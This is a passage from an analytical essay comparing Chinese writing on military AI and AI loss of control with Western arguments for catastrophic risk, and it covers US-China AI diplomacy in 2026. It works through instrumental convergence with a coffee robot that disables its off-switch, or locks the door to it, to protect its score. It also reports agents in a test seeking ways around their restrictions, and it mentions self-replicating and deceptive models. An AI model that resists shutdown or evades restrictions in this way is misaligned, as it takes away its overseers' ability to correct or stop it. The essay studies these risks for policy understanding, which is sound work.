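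Press coverage made the passage seem more prominent than it is. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) led with military AI, but Chen's essay discusses it in only one sentence, on the Iran war, and also covers Taiwan, terrorism, espionage and trade. Trivium China (2026) concluded that the war was making Beijing feel more urgency about military AI, among other things. That is plausible, but Chen runs a civilian intelligence service and has no authority over the PLA's weapons. In his September essay, he placed warfare last of six AI risks.

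The military's own plans are better evidence of urgency. Qi (2026) notes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that Xi has repeatedly called for faster 智能化 ("intelligentization"), the PLA's term for equipping itself with AI and related technology. In September 2025 the army paraded underwater drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous jets designed to fly beside piloted ones. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay on the site QOSHE, describes them as core parts of the army's future force. Sun Bolin (2026), an adviser to the Chinese Association of Automation, praises AI in *强军利器的人工智能技术* as a pillar of the drive to build a stronger army. The Lancaster study of 140 military articles also found that their authors overwhelmingly favoured rapid adoption.

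A military can consistently want both more AI and human control over it. An army needs weapons it can control, and the PLA has an additional reason to keep decisions away from machines because it answers to the Party. The writers covered in Bresnick's CSET review generally favoured developing military AI despite their worries, because they saw it as China's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent.

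Chinese strategists value AI partly because it shortens the cycle in which a force observes, decides and acts. Human control conflicts with this aim because the person is often the slowest part of the cycle. People can choose a campaign's objectives without slowing the force much, but requiring their approval for each shot against a swarm could mean losing the battle. Zhu and colleagues cite the argument that competition will push states to relax safety limits and may lead them to accept untested weapons. China's official statements offer no rule for deciding when human approval is worth the delay.

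Su and Yuan thought China was unlikely to propose any regulation restricting the development of military AI. The UN definition is consistent with that judgement, because China could use it to condemn uncontrollable weapons without giving up any it is likely to build.

### Machines with aims of their own

Very little of this writing concerns an AI whose goals differ from its commanders' goals. The closest example in an official text is the UN definition, which describes a weapon that cannot be stopped and learns beyond human expectations. Even that weapon could be a badly designed machine that keeps firing without having a goal of its own.

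Jiang's reference to *The Terminator* goes further, because the film's story begins with a defence network that becomes self-aware and turns on the people who try to shut it down. But he used it to criticise Washington and did not explain how a targeting program would come to resemble that network. Zhu and colleagues address the subject in one sentence, writing that self-evolving, self-replicating weapons are beyond human control and that such unpredictable superintelligence must not enter military use. Their source is a foreign article from 2009. One of the two controllability examples in Bresnick's table is a warning that people may be unable to control AI completely and that this could endanger society. This warning could apply to almost any kind of failure.

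The experts in the Sisson exchange treat the subjects as related but separate. Sun includes "uncontrolled self-learning" among the types of error that armies should record. Kahl recommends that the two countries work on loss of control over frontier models "in parallel" with military measures. Xiao wants the two countries to discuss existential risks and human control, but spends most of his contribution on mistrust between governments.

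Military engineering could still make an escape harder to stop. An enemy will try to jam a drone's radio or send it a false order to return. Many of the writers covered in the CSET review doubted that Chinese forces could keep their communications working in an intense war, so engineers have good reason to build drones that continue without contact and reject orders they cannot verify. These features do not give a drone the goal of resisting its own side, but if its software ever pursued the wrong goal, they would make it harder to recall.

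## Chinese passages beside Western arguments for catastrophic risk

A machine with the wrong goal is rare in Chinese military writing, but it is central to the best-known Western argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, restated it in *Human Compatible* (2019). As Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Russell thinks the main difficulty is getting machines to share human objectives, and not intelligence itself. Another philosopher, Joseph Carlsmith, split the argument into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It runs roughly like this:

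1. People will build AI agents that can plan and act better than humans at many important tasks.
2. Some of these agents will have goals that differ from what people wanted.
3. More power and less correction help with almost any goal, so such agents will tend to seek power and resist correction.
4. People may not notice in time, or may be unable to stop them.
5. Humanity could then die out or permanently lose control of its future.

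Carlsmith's own version has six steps. He estimated the chance of each one by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones held, and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10. The inputs are educated guesses, but multiplying them shows how much each premise matters, because halving the probability of any one step halves the result.

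### Instrumental convergence

The third premise relies on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate ones, because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

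Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch would lower its score by 0.05 because of the lost time. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it disables it, so a robot that acts only to maximise its score will disable the switch.

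The robot's designers could subtract 0.3 for tampering with the switch. That would lower the second figure to 0.65, and the robot would leave the switch alone. But the penalty covers only the kinds of tampering the designers thought of, so the robot might instead lock the door to the room where the switch is.

### Degrees of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This definition excludes the ten-minute lapse that Li Qiang's glossary definition of 失控 ("loss of control") would include.

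Specialists at the safety organisation Apollo Research found existing definitions too varied to be useful, so they compared scenarios instead. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws on 130 works and 12 concrete scenarios, which it sorts by the severity of the harm and the difficulty of interrupting it. It has three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event.
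- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The break-in at Hugging Face was probably a deviation. In 2025, TC260 wrote about loss of control that threatens human survival, which is close to the strict kind. A permanent takeover that left people alive doesn't fit any of the three kinds well, though it is one of the outcomes in the fifth premise.

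### Which premises Chinese authors accept

| Premise | Official texts | Scholars who worry about escape | Chinese sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very capable agents | Affirm, and mention AI that improves itself | Affirm, often including superintelligence | Some call superintelligence a sales pitch |
| 2. Goals that differ from ours | Mostly leave out, but ask for alignment methods | Affirm | Good and harm depend on the user |
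| 3. Power as a means to other goals | List the behaviour without a reason for it | Often replace it with consciousness or a will to survive | Seldom address it |
| 4. Failure to notice or stop | Affirm, as a gap in supervision | Affirm | Regulation can manage it |
| 5. Catastrophe | TC260 affirms the possibility; Xi and the security minister leave it out | Affirm | People overrate the risk |

Hardly anyone in the Chinese debate doubts that companies will build more capable agents. The disagreement is over how capable those agents will become. Computer scientists at Peking University, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster, would by default end in catastrophe. Their statement is conditional and includes no estimate of how likely such an explosion is.

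Scholars mostly accept the second premise, which is central to Zeng Yi's argument in *People's Daily*. Officials seldom discuss a machine's goals. TC260's request for better alignment algorithms implies that those goals can diverge from human ones, but Xi's phrase "trusted tool" suggests that the goals belong to the user. Gu Yekai, in the essay on the thousand-*li* horse, comes close to rejecting the premise by arguing that whether AI does good or harm depends on its users.

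Chinese authors are furthest from the Western argument on the third premise. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist who helped build China's internet censorship system, came fairly close to it in 2020. In a passage that Wasil and Durgin translate, he warned that AI systems might evolve until they needed to defend their "right to survive", and then harm people to protect themselves. Yoshua Bengio described a similar danger to the US Senate in 2023 but gave a different cause, saying that a goal which merely implies an AI's continued operation is equivalent to a goal of survival.

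If Fang is right, engineers can avoid the danger by making sure that no machine develops a drive to survive. That precaution doesn't help if Bengio is right, because an ordinary task can give a machine the same motive.

TC260 named some of the relevant abilities before it published the Framework. In security requirements from early 2024, it told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. It did not explain why a model would use these abilities, and in the passages that Wasil and Durgin quote, it did not set a test for them. The same document does set an exact rule for users, requiring providers to suspend anyone who enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day.

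Official authors are most comfortable with the fourth premise. The MSS notice on closed models and the May 2026 guidelines on agents both treat the problem as a gap in supervision that better products or monitoring would close. Western authors who accept the third premise are less hopeful because they expect the agent to try to keep that gap open.

The clearest Chinese statements on the fifth premise come from scientists. Zeng suggested in 2023 that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and asked why it should be kind to humans if humans are not kind to other species. This is an appeal to conscience as much as a prediction, and it assumes that the machine would learn from how humans behave. Bostrom and Russell argue, without that assumption, that a machine could ruin humanity without having any opinion of it, as builders destroy an anthill when they pour foundations.

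### Critics in the West

American officials don't usually set out the five premises either, so comparing Chinese regulators with American philosophers is a little unfair. President Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Representative Don Beyer took the danger seriously, telling a journalist that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was too high to ignore. Although Beyer gave a number, his position is much like TC260's, which is that escape cannot be ruled out.

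Western researchers are divided as well. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence alone. If they are right, Fang's scenario is unlikely unless people let AI systems evolve in competition with one another. Russell's coffee robot is the standard reply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on the first and fourth premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give people time to keep control by fairly ordinary means.

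Other Western authors reach the same conclusion without the third premise. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause the loss. They cite work by Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which economies, cultures and states slowly stop responding to what people want. Chen Yixin's complaint that AI has outgrown the law is closer to this argument than to Bostrom's, though Chen worries about the state's ability to govern, while Kulveit worries about humanity's.

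### A risk that suits American companies

Some Chinese authors object to how foreigners talk about existential risk but do not dispute any particular premise. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a CISS commentary, Dong (2025) asks why governments keep competing instead of uniting if AI really threatens everyone's survival, as experts keep declaring. Dong concludes that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition. On this account, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

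Dong applies the same reasoning to others, arguing that Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI because they have experience regulating data. In Dong's account, Chinese officials call AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong adds that each profession emphasises the dangers it knows how to handle.

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk may partly serve the interests of large AI companies, which can afford safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for stricter regulation in September 2026. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic helped set off that debate, accused Anthropic and its competitors of gambling with people's lives, which probably did not help the company. Tsinghua professors have also signed warnings about extinction, and they have no obvious reason to promote Silicon Valley.

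A claim can be true even if it serves somebody's interests. Dong accepts this, and writes that solid research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. Rivals' failure to cooperate is also weak evidence that a threat to their survival isn't real, because they can fail simply by not trusting each other to keep an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union could both see that nuclear war might destroy them, and they still took 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test to agree on a partial test ban.

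### Uranium and electricity

Su and Jia's warning against the nuclear analogy is about how to govern AI, and the Western argument for catastrophic risk does not depend on the analogy. Inspectors cannot count the copies of an AI model file the way they can count warheads or weigh uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since they are physical, scarce and fairly easy to track. A Chinese official may find an analogy based on chips even less attractive, because the United States already restricts China's access to them.

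Other Chinese experts use the analogy for a different purpose. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua compared AI to nuclear technology to convey the scale of the danger, and wondered whether humanity would have done better never to discover uranium. His comparison is compatible with Su and Jia's view that an arms control treaty is a poor model for AI.

Officials in Beijing seem to see AI as hugely useful and manageable through regulation. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told the AFP news agency that they think of it as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", not as a "god-in-a-box". His remarks appear in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*.

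This view would fit in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which also mentions electricity. It applies to most of what AI does today. Its weak point is that some of the agents in OpenAI's July test looked for a way around their restrictions, which electricity does not do with a circuit breaker. A defender could answer that the July agents did limited harm and that engineers learned from them, as car makers learned from crashes.

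The disagreement is largely about whether early failures will be small and visible enough to learn from. Regulators made cars safer over decades, and no single crash stopped them from trying again, as would happen if an AI system escaped for good. Tse himself says the official view is shifting. He said that jumps in capability, "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had all pushed the technology up Beijing's list of priorities.

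### Slowing down as containment

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that stricter regulation of the most advanced AI would require the United States and China to cooperate. According to the article that quotes Trump on the "sick conspiracy", the Chinese leadership and state-backed media, including the *Global Times*, called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" designed to give the United States an advantage. Rao also reported that Beijing had dismissed American calls to slow development. Trump, by contrast, claimed that such fears were meant to help China.

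Trump and the *Global Times* thus objected to much the same idea, each claiming that it favoured the other's country. Both suspicions make some sense if neither government trusts the other, because in any pause the country that complies loses ground to the country that cheats. A pause that both sides could verify would weaken both objections, though it would still preserve whatever lead the United States had when the pause began.

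Sun Chenghao of CISS told AFP that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to restrict its technological development. Evidence supports this suspicion. Amodei also wrote that others should actively prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on chips for China the same week.

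All of this concerns who should bear the burden of preventing an AI system from escaping human control, not whether one could escape. The call to slow down is not only American, since Zeng had made it in *People's Daily* that January, and that newspaper could not plausibly be accused of trying to contain China.

### Words that both sides have signed

Scientists have come closest to a common Chinese and Western text. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, and signatories to their statements include Bengio, Russell, Zhang Yaqin and Andrew Yao. In 2023, participants called for "clear red lines" that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

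Their Beijing statement of March 2024 was stronger. The signatories wrote that misuse or loss of control of unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They compared preventing this to averting nuclear war during the Cold War. They also proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and against systems that seek undue power. The statement covers much of the second, third and fifth premises. Chinese scientists signed it under their own names, but it did not commit their government.

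Governments have agreed on much less. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, China, the United States and other countries acknowledged "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase alludes to the second premise but does not explain it.

Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an official AI dialogue, and its first session took place as part of trade negotiations. A commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) announced the session on 24 September, along with tariff reductions and a trade council.

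Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published the results when it ended. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two countries established a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, scheduled another exchange for November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

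The two versions differ even in these few sentences. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so a researcher who searched American documents from these months for the term would greatly overestimate American concern with superintelligence.

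Neither version mentions loss of control or defines an incident. An escaped model would presumably count, but so might a cyberattack or an accident at a power station. Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

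Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent announced an agreement on a more specific point, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this agreement.

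Bessent also changed his wording, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. The narrower version would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small skirmish, which is how an exchange between two navies might begin. Until the two governments publish a text, it is safer to treat his remarks as an American description of a conversation than as an agreement both sides have signed.

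### Borrowing, concern or diplomacy

Chinese officials and Western researchers use similar words for the danger of losing control of AI, for at least three possible reasons. Chinese drafters may have borrowed the words from abroad, or they may have come to the same worry independently. The government may also use the words to send a diplomatic signal, whether or not it shares the worry. These explanations predict different things, although more than one can be true.

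If drafters borrowed the words, the Chinese lists should resemble earlier foreign ones, often without the reasoning. The Framework's escape passage fits this pattern well. TC260 published the Framework six months after the Beijing statement, and both mention self-replication and power-seeking, but the passage leaves out the reasoning. The wording could plausibly have come through the Chinese scientists who helped write the Beijing statement, since they were in Beijing and moved in the same circles as the government's advisers. Because of their part in writing it, the source was only partly foreign.

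If Chinese concern arose independently, we would expect warnings older than the imported vocabulary, reasons that Western authors don't give, and attention to the problem in documents that foreigners are unlikely to read. In 1999, long before Bostrom's book, Liu Yidong was writing about knowledge that can cause ruin. Fang's warning about a right to survive has its own reasoning. TC260 put its caution about self-replicating models in technical requirements for domestic companies, an unlikely place for a statement meant to impress foreigners. None of this rules out foreign influence, since Bostrom's book had been available in Chinese since 2015 and the idea of a rebellious machine is much older than that. But the regulator's briefing of September 2026 is hard to explain as borrowing, because its concern about escape came directly from recent incidents.

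If these statements are a diplomatic signal, they should be more prominent when addressed to foreign audiences, cluster around summits and commit China to little. Xi's best-known statements meet all three conditions. He spoke of human control at an international conference in Shanghai and twice in meetings with Trump. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry tied the AI dialogue to the broader relationship with Washington and insisted on the United Nations as the main channel for global rules. Xi's statements also had an audience beyond the United States. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi could therefore look like the responsible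 leader without giving anything up.

Signalling explains the domestic texts less well. The MSS wrote its August notice for the Chinese public, and it contained little that would interest a foreign diplomat. Chinese companies would have to spend money to follow the agent guidelines. On the present evidence, borrowing best explains the Framework's vocabulary, independent concern best explains the regulators' response to the events of 2026, and diplomacy probably explains much of the wording at summits.

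The new incident channel could provide better evidence of whether Beijing's concern is sincere. A government that only wanted to look responsible would gladly receive American warnings and discuss principles. It would be much less willing to report that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control, because the report would embarrass a leading company and might invite further sanctions. If Beijing ever sent such a report, it would be hard to explain as an attempt to look responsible. Outsiders could infer less from silence, since China may have no incident to report, and either government may keep the messages secret.
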